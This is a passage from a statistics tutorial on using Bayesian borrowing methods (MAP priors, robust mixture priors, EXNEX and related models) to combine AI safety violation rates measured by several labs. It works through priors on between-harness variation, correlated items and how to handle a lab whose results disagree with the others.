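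The ceiling is also a quick check on other people's priors. For the spondylitis trial, a tau of 0.35 and a response rate of 25% give a ceiling of about 43 patients. The trial's Beta(11, 32) prior is worth 43 patients, even though it was built from just eight trials of modest size. It looks somewhat too informative, unless its statisticians had reason to expect a smaller tau.

### Choosing the prior on tau

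So far the example has treated tau as known. In practice it has to be estimated from the data, and four labs are too few to estimate it precisely. Their log odds have a variance of 0.021, less than the 0.035 that sampling error alone would produce, so the standard estimate of tau is zero. However, the counts are only 2.6 times as probable with a tau of zero as with 0.25, and about ten times as probable as with 0.5. Plugging in zero means treating the labs' 800 items as if they came from the target harness.

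In *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with tumor rates in laboratory animals. One of their methods estimates a beta prior directly from past control groups. When those groups vary less than chance would predict, the estimated prior becomes far too strong, so they capped its parameters at the numbers of animals observed. Even with this cap, the method tended to produce too many false alarms in simulations where old and new controls were comparable. The MAP prior, which allows for uncertainty in tau, was slightly conservative.

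A flat prior on tau isn't neutral. Neuenschwander and colleagues warn that a uniform prior with a large upper limit essentially discards the historical data, because it puts most of its probability on unrealistic values. Röver and colleagues add that an unbounded uniform prior doesn't work with fewer than three studies. They also advise against the inverse-gamma distribution, an older default that often favors very large values.

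The table applies six more reasonable priors to the same four labs. The last column uses the normal approximation above, averaged over the plausible values of tau and rounded to the nearest five. This approximation matches variances, which tends to give low figures, so RBesT's default would give higher ones.

| Prior on tau | Median | 95% of probability is below | Target items the MAP prior is worth |
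|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 170 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 95 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 60 |
| Half-normal, scale 1.3 | 0.89 | 2.6 | 55 |
| Log-normal from medical meta-analyses | 0.28 | 1.16 | 100 |
| Log-normal from harness effects | 0.50 | 1.08 | 35 |

The same 800 results can provide as much information as anywhere from 35 to 170 items, depending on a choice the analyst makes before looking at them. This choice has a large effect on the answer when there are only three to five labs, but would matter little with thirty.

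The first three rows are generic choices. Röver and colleagues consider values of tau from 0.1 to 0.5 "reasonable", 0.5 to 1 "fairly high" and anything above 1 "fairly extreme", using categories from an earlier textbook. A half-normal prior with scale 0.5 puts only 5% of its probability in the extreme category. These categories were meant for odds ratios, which compare two groups within a trial, so whatever raises the rate in both groups cancels out. Violation rates resemble the rate in a single group, where such effects don't cancel, so they may well vary more. For the placebo rates, both Neuenschwander and colleagues and Weber and colleagues chose scale 1.

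The fourth row follows a rule that Menssen and colleagues use for rates below 20%, which sets the scale to half the standard deviation of one observation, or 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). At 17.6%, this is reasonable if cautious. At 1%, it gives a scale of 5, which seems far too wide for a single model tested on similar requests because it allows violations on almost no requests in some harnesses and almost all requests in others. Menssen and colleagues also couldn't always compute a MAP prior in their simulations at a rate of 1%, so a team that expects rare violations should try its software on made-up data first.

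A prior can also come from a bank of earlier meta-analyses. Röver and colleagues describe one fitted to medical trials in the Cochrane database, a large collection of systematic reviews (fifth row). A reanalysis of METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools applied this approach to an AI study. The trial had found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A single study contains no information about variation between studies, so the prior supplies all of it. Under a weak prior, a repeat of the trial could have found that developers with AI took anywhere from an eighth of the usual time to nearly ten times as long. With variation and average effects typical of medical trials, the range narrowed to between half and 2.4 times the usual time. The second range is more believable, but it assumes that studies of AI tools vary about as much as medical trials do, and the reanalysis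 suggests that they vary more.

No comparable bank exists for AI safety tests. The closest substitute is the set of measured harness effects, which has a central value of 0.5. The last row of the table uses a log-normal prior centered on that value, with 95% of its probability between 0.2 and 1.25. This prior gives the lowest figure, even though two of the half-normal priors have higher medians. The half-normal priors allow tau to be near zero, and the four labs' close agreement pulls it there. The log-normal prior nearly rules out values near zero, so under it much of the agreement is due to luck.

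The right prior depends on whether four independently built harnesses could plausibly have almost no effect on the violation rate. Three government institutes still differed by about 0.2 on a mathematics test after debugging their code together, although sampling error explains part of that. For labs that haven't debugged their code together, the log-normal prior seems the better default, but it rests on limited evidence about harness effects. If the labs have compared code and share a judge, a half-normal prior with scale 0.25 or 0.5 is easier to defend.

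Since no single prior is clearly correct, the team should report results for several. According to Penn's (2026) *bayprior*, a software package for documenting priors, FDA's draft guidance calls for companies to show that their conclusions hold under such a sensitivity analysis. The package also exports the full posterior for tau, so a reviewer can see how much variation the analysis assumed. Röver and colleagues suggest using priors that run from small to large values of tau, because the posteriors then fall in the same order. They consider overestimating tau less harmful than underestimating it, within reason, because it moves the analysis toward using the target data alone. If the team would approve the deployment with a half-normal scale of 0.25 but not with the log-normal prior, its decision depends on an assumption about harnesses, and adding target items would help more than further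 modeling.

### When 200 items are not 200 observations

The binomial model assumes that every item is an independent observation. If a lab's 200 items are 20 questions in ten wordings each, that assumption is wrong. Menssen and colleagues give the variance of a count when observations within a group are correlated:

n p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

In their setting the group is all the animals in one study. Here it is the m wordings of one question, and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on any two of them. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor in brackets is 5.5, so the 200 items carry as much information as about 36 independent ones. Repeated runs of one item have the same effect.

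If all four labs had built their tests this way, the prior would be worth 54 target items instead of 78 with a tau of 0.25, and 18 instead of 20 with a tau of 0.5. The correction matters most when the harnesses are similar, since sampling error is then a larger part of the total. Ignoring it also inflates the estimate of tau, because the labs' results would scatter more than the binomial model predicts and the excess would be counted as variation between harnesses. Even with identical harnesses, the estimate would tend to be near 0.4.

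Shared items push tau in the opposite direction. Suppose all four labs used the same 200 questions, and their sampling error comes entirely from which questions the benchmark contains. This error is then identical at every lab, so averaging the labs doesn't reduce it. With tau known to be 0.25, the prior would be worth 60 items instead of 78. The four labs in the example agree more closely than sampling error predicts, but independent labs with identical true rates would agree at least this well about 38% of the time, so the counts alone can't be used to tell whether the items overlap.

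When a lab's raw count overstates how much information its results contain, the analyst can instead enter the log odds with a corrected standard error, which RBesT accepts. That standard error can also include the uncertainty added by correcting a judge's errors. This doesn't work for a source with no violations, because its log odds are infinite. There, the analyst can keep the binomial model and reduce the number of items, for example by entering 0 violations in 36 items instead of 0 in 200.

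## Adding a vague component so that conflict reduces borrowing

The robust MAP prior, introduced in the first section, protects against prior-data conflict by mixing the MAP prior with a vague component:

robust MAP prior = (1 − w) × MAP prior + w × vague component.

The vague weight w is the probability, set before the test, that the sources are irrelevant. The vague component is roughly what the team would believe about the violation rate if no other lab had tested the model. Many papers instead use w for the weight on the MAP prior, so it helps to check the definition before copying a value.

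### How the weights change

With a tau of 0.5, the four labs in the previous section gave a prior close to Beta(3.6, 16.9). We round this to Beta(4, 16) to simplify the arithmetic, which gives a prior with a mean of 20% that carries as much information as 20 test items. Suppose the team gives this prior a weight of 0.8 and a uniform vague component, Beta(1, 1), the remaining 0.2, and then finds 16 violations in 40 target items.

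The update follows the same steps as for the beta mixtures in the previous section. The MAP prior becomes Beta(20, 40), with a mean of 33.3%, and the vague component becomes Beta(17, 25), with a mean of 40.5%.

Next, the team multiplies each component's weight by that component's pre-test probability of 16 violations. Under the uniform component, all 41 possible counts are equally likely, so the probability is 1/41, or 2.44%. Under Beta(4, 16), it is 1.74%. The products are 0.2 × 0.0244 = 0.0049 and 0.8 × 0.0174 = 0.0139, so the new vague weight is 0.0049/(0.0049 + 0.0139), or 0.26. The posterior mean is 0.74 × 33.3% + 0.26 × 40.5%, or 35.2%.

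For any count y, the rule is

new vague weight = w f_V(y)/[w f_V(y) + (1 − w) f_M(y)],

where f_V(y) and f_M(y) are the probabilities of y violations under the vague component and the MAP prior. If the MAP prior is itself a mixture of beta distributions, the vague component simply joins the mixture and the same rule applies to every part.

| Violations in 40 items | Observed rate | New vague weight | Posterior mean | Posterior mean with the MAP prior alone |
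|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 0.06 | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| 12 | 30% | 0.11 | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| 16 | 40% | 0.26 | 35.2% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.60 | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| 24 | 60% | 0.91 | 58.3% | 46.7% |

The safeguard works well when the conflict is large. With 24 violations, the MAP prior alone gives an estimate 13 points below the observed rate, and the robust prior reduces the gap to less than 2 points.

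Even a very small test can quickly shift weight to the vague component. In *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights*, Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) return to the spondylitis trial, with its Beta(11, 32) prior and six new placebo patients. They add a uniform component with a weight of 0.25 and suppose that four of the six patients had responded. The vague weight rises to 0.525, and the 95% interval for the response rate runs from 20% to 87%. With the original prior alone, it would have run from 19% to 44%, which is far too narrow when two-thirds of the new patients have responded.

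### Moderate conflict

The other labs' results distort the estimate most when the conflict is moderate. In the 40-item example, the posterior mean is 2.9 percentage points below the observed rate at 12 violations and 4.8 points below at 16. The gap peaks at 4.9 points at 17 violations, then falls to 4.0 at 20 and 1.7 at 24.

Moderate conflict is also hard to notice. If the team expected about 20% and observed 60%, someone would look for the cause. But 40% could be bad luck, since the MAP prior gives about a 1 in 18 chance of 16 or more violations.

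Here the distortion understates danger, because the target harness produces more violations than the other labs found. The probability that the true rate exceeds 40% is 52% with the target test alone and a uniform prior, but 24% with the robust prior. A team that refuses to deploy when this probability is above 30% would therefore refuse under the uniform prior but not under the robust one. When the target looks safer than the sources, the distortion makes the estimate more cautious. With no violations in 40 items, the robust estimate is 4.9%, compared with 2.4% from the target test alone.

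A moderately surprising result can lower the vague weight. At 12 violations, the weight falls from 0.20 to 0.11, although the observed rate is one and a half times the rate the team expected from the labs' data. Beta(4, 16) is fairly wide, so it still gives 12 violations a higher probability than the uniform component does. In this example, any count from 1 to 14 lowers the vague weight. Menssen and colleagues found a similar threshold in data from animal studies, where six findings in the current control group slightly raised the weight of the historical data and seven lowered it.

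The team should therefore report the estimate from its own 40 items next to the robust one. A gap of several points deserves an explanation even if the vague weight is low. Down-weighting also leaves some error in trials. In *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (Pan, 2026), a robust prior still had a bias of −4.8 percentage points after borrowing from data with misclassified outcomes.

### Choosing the weight

Menssen and colleagues interpret a vague weight of 0.2 as a 20% chance of prior-data conflict and compare this weight with 0.5. Kidwell, Roychoudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development*, chose 0.5 for a hypothetical trial in a degenerative brain disease because they expected it to differ considerably from the three earlier trials. Neuenschwander and colleagues suggest that it is often enough to choose the vague weight from 0.1, 0.25,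 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

The running example shows what the team gains and loses with different weights. The table's middle column expresses the posterior's variance as a number of test items.

| Vague weight before the test | Items the posterior is worth after 8 violations | Posterior mean after 16 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 34.3% |
| 0.2 | 58 | 35.2% |
| 0.5 | 54 | 37.5% |
| 0.75 | 49 | 39.1% |
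| 0.9 | 45 | 40.0% |

Raising the vague component's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 loses about four items' worth of information when the target agrees with the labs, but it roughly halves the distortion at 16 violations, from 4.8 points to 2.5. This seems worthwhile when understating a violation rate is worse than overstating it. A weight of 0.5 is a sensible default for labs that haven't compared code, though 0.2 is easier to defend when the labs have compared code and share a judge.

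Most people find it hard to say how probable it is that a set of sources is irrelevant. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, propose asking experts a more concrete question: at what observed value would they be 50% confident that the old data are relevant and 50% confident that they are not? The analyst then works backward to the weight. For a violation count y at which the team would be evenly divided, the formula is

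w = f_M(y)/[f_M(y) + f_V(y)].

If 14 violations in 40 would leave the team evenly divided on whether the other labs' results apply, the formula gives the vague component a weight of 0.56. With a weight of 0.2, the team would not be evenly divided until it saw about 19 violations, a rate of almost 48% when the other labs' results suggested 20%. Few engineers would wait that long before doubting that those results apply.

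Colleagues may disagree about the weight, and it is tempting to express that uncertainty by giving w its own probability distribution. Neuenschwander and colleagues show that this makes no difference to the estimate of a single rate. Averaging the robust prior over the possible values of w gives

(1 − E[w]) × MAP prior + E[w] × vague component,

where E[w] is the mean of w. If half the team favors 0.1 and half favors 0.5, the result is the same as using 0.3. In the spondylitis example, they ran both versions and got the same answer, apart from simulation error.

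The result is different when several rates share one uncertain weight. Suppose the team estimates separate rates for fraud, malware and privacy violations, and gives the shared weight a uniform distribution. The prior probability that the sources are irrelevant for malware is then 50%. Learning that they are irrelevant for fraud would raise it to 67%. This is reasonable if the same feature of the harness would affect all three categories. With separate fixed weights, a conflict in one category doesn't change how much the estimates for the others borrow.

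### Choosing the vague component

The vague component's center, spread and shape each affect the result. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2025) varied all three, along with the weight, in simulated trials with normally distributed outcomes. The smallest design had 20 new patients and a prior based on 15 earlier ones. The study mainly tracked the type I error rate, the chance of declaring that an ineffective drug works. The equivalent mistake in a safety test is to declare an unsafe model acceptable.

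Giving more weight to the old data produced larger gains when old and new data agreed and larger losses when they didn't. Analysts often center the vague component on the old data's mean and give it one patient's worth of information. With that choice, the type I error rate eventually approached 100% as the conflict grew. By then the old data had lost almost all their weight, but the vague component still pulled the estimate toward the old mean, and that pull grows without limit as the two means move apart.

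Weru and colleagues describe several ways to cap the error rate. In a trial without a control group, the analyst can center the vague component on the value that separates success from failure. In any trial, the analyst can center it on the mean of the new data, which uses the data twice and makes the posterior slightly too narrow. They found no serious problems with this in their simulations, although it produced more posteriors with two peaks. The analyst can also keep the old center and replace the normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, such as a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This caused slightly more errors at moderate conflict and far fewer at extreme conflict, but it requires more computation.

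A violation rate can't go below 0 or above 1, which limits the influence of a vague component. Ratta and colleagues confirm that the error rate doesn't approach 100% for yes-or-no outcomes. The component's mean still matters. If the team replaces Beta(1, 1) with Beta(0.4, 1.6), which is also worth two items but has the same 20% mean as the MAP prior, the estimate falls from 46.0% to 43.7% after 20 violations and from 58.3% to 55.8% after 24. The new component gives less probability to high rates, so it gains weight more slowly when the target looks dangerous. The uniform component is therefore the better choice for a safety test here.

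A team working on the log-odds scale needs a normal distribution instead. Weru and colleagues mention one with mean 0 and variance π²/3 (a standard deviation of about 1.8), which approximates a uniform distribution of rates.

A uniform component works poorly when violations are rare. Suppose the labs' results give a MAP prior of Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, and the team then finds 3 violations in 40 items, or 7.5%. This is more than seven times the expected rate, but the weight on the uniform component rises only from 0.20 to 0.27, and the estimate is 4.7%. The uniform component gives 90% of its probability to rates above 10%, so it predicts 3 violations only slightly better than the MAP prior does.

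If the team believes that rates above 30% are very unlikely even in an unfamiliar harness, it could use Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10% and 95% of its probability below 28%. The vague weight then rises to 0.62 and the estimate to 6.0%. However, this component carries as much information as 10 items, so it would cause a large error if the team were wrong about the upper limit. With 24 violations in 40 items, the component's own estimate would be 50%, compared with an observed rate of 60%. A team that expects rare violations should work through a few possible counts before choosing a vague component.

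### When the component is too vague

If the vague component has a fixed weight, making it as uninformative as possible lets the old data dominate the result even when the new data conflict with them. A component that spreads its probability over a huge range gives very little to any particular result, so even a badly wrong MAP prior may predict the result better. This is a form of Lindley's paradox, which concerns comparisons between a precise hypothesis and a very diffuse one.

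For rates, the extreme case is a beta distribution with both parameters close to zero, which puts nearly all its probability on rates near 0% and 100%. Suppose the team tries to make the vague component neutral by using Beta(0.01, 0.01), and keeps w at 0.2. This nearly disables the safeguard. After 20 violations in 40 items, the vague weight is 0.03 instead of 0.60. After 24 violations, it is 0.17 instead of 0.91, and the estimate is 48.9%, about 11 points below the observed rate.

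The usual remedy is a vague component worth about one observation. Ratta and colleagues argue that the paradox arises only because analysts fix the weight without considering the spread. If a wider component also receives more weight, the two changes can cancel. In the running example, a prior weight of 0.9 on Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives the vague component posterior weights of 0.07, 0.10, 0.21, 0.52 and 0.88 after 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 violations, close to those from a prior weight of 0.2 on Beta(1, 1).

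Ratta and colleagues compared two vague components in a simulated trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and an informative prior worth 100 patients. One component was worth one patient and had a weight of 0.5. The other was worth a sixty-fourth of a patient and had a weight of 0.89. Both designs had 80% power, and their maximum type I error rates over the plausible range of conflict were 16.8% and 16.5%, against a target of 5%. The wider component did better only when the conflict was extreme. For yes-or-no outcomes, a beta component with very small parameters and a matching weight had a lower maximum error rate than Beta(0.5, 0.5).

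*Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* gives another example, from a redesigned asthma trial in adolescents. It compares vague components worth 1, 0.1 and 0.0001 patients. The weights on the old data that gave the required power and error rate were 0.125, 0.043 and 0.0014, respectively. All three versions needed 221 patients and behaved almost identically. So "we gave the earlier results a 50% weight" means little unless the analyst also specifies the vague component.

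Borrowing can also exceed the prior weight. In the running example, the weight on the MAP prior rises from 0.80 to 0.94 after 8 violations. The paper's proposed method prevents this by scaling the update so that the best-matching result leaves the weight on the old data unchanged and every other result lowers it. In the same example, 16 violations would then reduce the weight from 0.80 to 0.54 and give an estimate of 36.4%. However, the formulas don't cover tests with no violations, which are common in safety work.

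### Posteriors with two peaks

A robust prior mixes an informative component with a vague one, so the posterior can have two peaks. This doesn't happen in the running example, because the MAP prior is worth only 20 items and its estimate stays close to the target's. Suppose instead that the labs had compared code and their results supported Beta(40, 160), worth 200 items. After 16 violations in 40 items, the posterior has one peak near 23%, which mainly reflects the labs' results, and another near 40%, which mainly reflects the target data. At 30%, the curve is only about half as high as the shorter peak. The posterior mean is 34%, which is less plausible than either 23% or 40%.

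Weru and colleagues measured how often the posterior has two peaks. This was less common when the old data had a low weight or when the new trial was large relative to the old one, and more common when the vague component was wider. They regard two strong peaks as a sign of conflict that the robust component has only partly resolved. With two peaks, the 95% region of most plausible values may split into two separate intervals.

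In such a case, the team should report both possibilities instead of the mean. Here, there is a 62% probability that the sources are irrelevant and the rate is around 40%, and a 38% probability that they are relevant and the rate is around 23%. The team can still calculate the probability that the rate exceeds a safety limit, but that probability may depend heavily on w. Running more target items would help most. If the team can't run any more, it should look for a difference between the harnesses that would explain the two peaks.

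### Letting the data set the weight

Some methods set the starting weight using the target data. The best known is the self-adapting mixture (SAM) prior. According to Chen and colleagues, it sets the weight using a likelihood ratio and a difference that the analyst considers clinically relevant. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) uses a SAM prior to include historical controls in a trial analysis.

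A simple version shows how this speeds up the response to conflict. Suppose the team decides that a difference of 10 points matters, and then finds 12 violations in 40 items. This count is about three times as probable at a true rate of 30% as at 20%, so the team starts with a vague weight of 0.76 instead of 0.2. After the usual update, the vague weight is 0.60 instead of 0.11, and the estimate is 29.3% instead of 27.1%, which removes most of the distortion at moderate conflict.

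Such methods have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues classify SAM as an empirical Bayes procedure, meaning that the prior depends on the outcomes it is later combined with. Weru and colleagues note that empirical Bayes methods often have good error rates but lose the guarantee of Bayesian optimality. Before the test, the team can publish only the rule for choosing its prior, not the full prior. It must also choose and justify the relevant difference, which may be as hard as choosing w. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) adds that, when the weight depends on the data, analysts have to find the exact type I error rate by simulation, although they can still cap it.

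SAM can also borrow too little. *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data* (2024) simulated five scenarios, and in four of them a SAM version of the MAP prior had nearly the same power as using the current data alone. In one of those four, the trials were exchangeable and an ordinary MAP prior increased the power. In *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024), which used a single historical response rate, SAM gained more power than the paper's own method when the old and new rates agreed, but the old data distorted SAM's results more when the rates differed. How much SAM borrows therefore depends heavily on the setting, and neither setting closely resembles a few labs with different harnesses.

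An advantage of a fixed weight for safety results is that critics can check it. Outsiders may distrust a weight that a developer calculated after seeing the target result. A team that still prefers SAM should publish the relevant difference and the code before it runs the target test.

### What the vague component can't do

The weights change only when there are target data. Without any, the vague component just widens the prior. In the running example, the MAP prior has a mean of 20% and a 95% interval from 6% to 40%. Adding the uniform component with a weight of 0.2 moves the mean to 26% and widens the interval to between 5% and 88%. These changes come entirely from the team's choice of w and vague component. They reflect doubt about the sources but don't show whether that doubt is justified.

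A handful of items provides little evidence about whether the new data conflict with the prior. If the team ran only 5 items and found 2 violations, the observed rate would again be 40%, but the vague weight would fall slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18. With 40 items at the same rate, it would rise to 0.26.

The vague weight also applies to all the sources together. Chen and colleagues list the whole body of historical data as the unit that a robust MAP prior discounts. Suppose three labs report rates of about 10%, a fourth reports 40%, and the target test also finds 40%. The fourth lab's harness is probably the best guide to the target, but raising the vague weight reduces the influence of all four labs. If one faulty source distorts a prior based on otherwise sound results, the update discounts the sound results too.

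## Finding and discounting a single source that disagrees with the others

Suppose a fifth lab, E, tests the same model as labs A to D. Those four found 30, 36, 40 and 34 violations in 200 items each, or 17.5% overall. Lab E finds 110 in 200, or 55%. It met the same admission rules as the others, and the team has converted its score to the common scale. Lab E is a discordant source, meaning that its result differs from the others by more than sampling error and ordinary harness differences can explain.

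### What lab E does to the MAP prior

An ordinary MAP prior can account for lab E only by assuming that harnesses in general differ more, so tau has to rise. The DerSimonian-Laird formula, a standard shortcut in meta-analysis, shows by how much. For k labs with log odds xᵢ and sampling variances vᵢ, let uᵢ = 1/vᵢ, and let x̄ be the average log odds weighted by uᵢ. Then

Q = Σuᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

tau² = (Q − (k − 1))/(Σuᵢ − Σuᵢ²/Σuᵢ), or zero if this is negative.

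If labs differed only by sampling error, Q would be about k − 1. For labs A to D, Q is 1.8, below the expected 3, so the estimate of tau is zero. Adding lab E raises Q to 107, compared with an expected 4.

| | Labs A to D | Labs A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated tau | 0 | 0.89 |
| Central estimate | 17.6% | 23% |
| 95% range for a new harness | 15% to 20% | 4% to 67% |
| Target items the prior is worth | Nearly 800 | 5 |

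Four labs are too few to justify a tau of zero, so the middle column is too optimistic. A tau of 0.5 is a fairer starting point, and it gave a range of 7% to 39% and a prior worth 20 items. Even from there, adding the one lab that disagrees removes three-quarters of the information in the other four.

The same thing happens with real trial data. *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data* altered one of the eight historical placebo groups used for the spondylitis trial, raising its responders from 19 to 31 out of 51. With the other seven groups unchanged, the information that the MAP prior contributed to the new trial fell from the equivalent of 37 patients to 11.

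The vague component discounts all the labs together, so it can't correct a MAP prior that is already too wide. If the target test finds 8 violations in 40 items, the posterior is equivalent to about 60 items with the four-lab prior and about 45 with the five-lab prior. Raising the vague weight only moves the 45 toward 42, the value with a uniform prior and no other labs. To recover the agreement among labs A to D, the team needs a method that can discount lab E separately.

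### Predicting each lab from the others

The usual diagnostic is to leave out one lab, predict its result from the rest, and see how surprising the actual result is. Without lab E, the other four predict log odds of about −1.55 for a new lab. The variance of that prediction is

tau² + (tau² + 0.035)/4 + 0.020,

where the last term is lab E's own sampling variance. Its observed log odds are 0.20.

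| Tau | Lab E's distance from the prediction, in standard deviations | Chance of a result at least this far away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.3 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1 in 370 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 in 8 |

Lab E is therefore either an extreme outlier or only mildly unusual, depending on tau, and four labs provide little information about tau. Averaging over the log-normal prior based on measured harness effects gives about a 1 in 250 chance of a result this odd. Because the team checked five labs, the chance that at least one would look this odd is up to five times higher, or about 1 in 50. This is good evidence that something is different about lab E, but not proof.

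The check misses smaller discrepancies. With a tau of 0.5, the 95% range for a lab that tests 200 items runs from about 6% to about 40%, so a lab that reported 35%, twice the rate of the others, would pass.

Leaving out one lab at a time can miss both labs when two are discordant. Suppose lab D had also found 110 violations. When the team leaves out lab E, lab D's result remains in the data and raises the estimate of tau to 0.97. Lab E's result is then only 1.2 standard deviations from its prediction, too small a gap to prompt an investigation.

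Holzhauer and Weber similarly argue in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach* that analysts with limited samples can rarely rule out chance when a prior and new data disagree, so "prior-data conflict" is shorthand for a continuum of tension. For the same reason, the team should read lab E's transcripts if this check gives a surprising result, but shouldn't exclude the lab automatically.

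### When the majority shares a mistake

Labs that share a judge or a prompt set can agree without confirming one another, and they can outvote a lab that is right. Suppose the true violation rate is 55% in every harness. Labs A to D all use the same judge model, which catches 30% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. Each would report 17.4% on average (0.30 × 55% + 0.02 × 45%), almost exactly what they did report. Lab E, which had people read every answer, would report 55%.

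Every method in this section would then discount lab E, the only correct lab, and adding labs that use the same judge as the others would make lab E look even more like an outlier.

The safest response is to count labs that share a judge or a prompt set as one source. This reduces the five labs to two sources, one at 17.5% and one at 55%, and the standard deviation of their log odds is 1.24. With only two sources, no statistical method can be used to identify which is the outlier. The resulting prior is nearly vague, which is appropriate until someone has checked the judge.

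Discounting a source also doesn't show why it differs. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, point out that a single discount can't separate a difference in who took part from a difference in how outcomes arose. In lab E's case, the same discount could reflect harder requests, a stricter judge or a harness that actually makes the model less safe. The next section considers which of these would be a reason to believe lab E over the other labs.

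### A separate switch for each lab

The most direct remedy is the exchangeability-nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* gives its equations for cancer trials that test one drug in several patient groups. Applied to labs, the model for lab i's true log odds is

θᵢ ~ Normal(mu, tau²) with probability πᵢ

θᵢ ~ Normal(m, s²) with probability 1 − πᵢ.

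In the first case, the lab belongs with the others, and its result helps to estimate mu and tau. In the second, the lab is separate from the others, and its result does not affect the prediction for the target. The analyst sets πᵢ, m and s in advance, then uses the data to update the probability of each case.

Suppose tau is 0.5 and the standalone distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.8, which is roughly uniform on the scale of rates. Lab E's result is about 29 times as probable if it stands alone as if it belongs with A to D. If the team gave each lab a 20% chance of standing alone, that probability rises to 88% for lab E and falls to about 5% for lab A. The predicted range for a new harness is 7% to 41%, and the prior carries as much information as about 19 items. Both are close to what the team had before lab E published.

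The result depends on the width of the standalone distribution, for the same reason that the width of the vague component matters. If s were 10, lab E's result would be only about 5 times as probable under the standalone distribution, and the 88% would fall to 57%. The prior on tau matters too, because if it favors large values, lab E's result can be explained as ordinary variation. The log-normal prior used above avoids this problem here, giving a ratio of about 37.

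After EXNEX has set lab E aside, the prior is almost as narrow as if the lab had never been included. But lab E is also evidence about how often a harness is very different from the others, and the target is another harness. If the team started with no idea of that proportion and has now seen one such harness in five, a simple estimate of the chance that the next one is very different is 2/7, or 29%. It would be reasonable to raise the target's vague weight from 0.2 to about 0.3. A standard EXNEX analysis with fixed probabilities doesn't make this adjustment.

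Some published analyses allow only the new trial to differ from the rest. Roychoudhury and Neuenschwander (2019), in *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial*, combined nine earlier studies of ovarian cancer with a tenth, in which the observed median survival was 2.7 years. Treating all ten as exchangeable gave an estimate of 2.01 years for the tenth. Giving the tenth a 50% chance of standing alone gave 2.59 years. This option plays the same role as the vague component, but in a combined analysis of all the data, and a discordant earlier study can still inflate tau. They mention a separate weight for each trial as a possible extension, which the five-lab problem requires.

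Holzhauer and Weber's robust combined analysis also can't single out lab E, because it adds one shift shared by all the earlier trials. The prior on that shift has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so small shifts shrink toward zero while large ones remain. Holzhauer and Weber report that this method handles moderate conflict better than a robust MAP prior does.

### Heavier tails for differences between labs

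Extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution, so a single outlier raises the estimate of tau. A Student t distribution with few degrees of freedom makes occasional large departures more plausible, so the model can treat lab E's result as one of them.

A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5 gives a best estimate of 18.8% for the center, compared with 23.4% for a normal distribution with a tau of 0.5. The t distribution gives Lab E about a fifth of the weight of a typical lab among the other four. The analyst doesn't have to say in advance which labs might be discordant, or define a standalone distribution.

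The prediction for the target also has heavy tails. Half of its probability lies between 14% and 25%, but the 95% range is about 5% to 53%, even before accounting for uncertainty about the center. This is sensible, because the target will probably resemble labs A to D but could be an outlier like E. The team still has to choose the degrees of freedom, because five labs are too few to estimate how heavy the tails are.

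A related model measures each lab's difference from the target instead of from a common average. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026), in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, describe a version in which

θᵢ = θ* + βᵢ, with βᵢ ~ Normal(0, λᵢ²τ²).

Here θ* is the target's log odds, βᵢ is lab i's bias, τ sets how large biases are overall, and λᵢ lets one lab's bias be much larger than the rest. Both τ and λᵢ have heavy-tailed priors. This combination, called a horseshoe prior, pulls small biases toward zero and leaves large ones almost untouched, so it suits a case where most labs match the target and one doesn't. The estimated βᵢ shows how far lab i differs from the target, but Ohigashi and colleagues warn against reading it as the amount borrowed from that lab.

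### Averaging over which labs belong with the target

*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes multi-source exchangeability models, which consider every possible set of labs that might share the target's rate. Each lab has an indicator that is 1 if its rate is exactly the target's and 0 if its rate is unrelated. Five labs give 2⁵ = 32 patterns of indicators. For each pattern, the method pools the target's data with data from the labs marked 1. It then averages the 32 results, giving more weight to patterns that fit the data better.

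If the target test finds 8 violations in 40 items, the method correctly gives lab E almost no chance of belonging with the target. But it assumes that tau is exactly zero among the included labs, so labs A to D can contribute as much information as hundreds of test items, compared with 20 if tau were 0.5.

A target result between the two groups causes a worse problem. Suppose the target test finds 14 violations in 40, or 35%. With uniform priors on the rates and equal prior probabilities for the patterns, the method estimates the target's rate at about 19%, which is below the 95% range of about 22% to 51% from the target test alone. The earlier MAP prior, Beta(4, 16), would have given an estimate of 30%.

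The estimate is so low because labs A to D agree with one another. Their counts are nearly 700 times as probable if the four labs share one rate as if their rates are unrelated. The method has no pattern in which the four share a rate that differs from the target's, so their agreement counts as evidence that they match the target. The same would happen with labs that agreed because they shared a faulty judge, so this method seems a poor choice for safety results.

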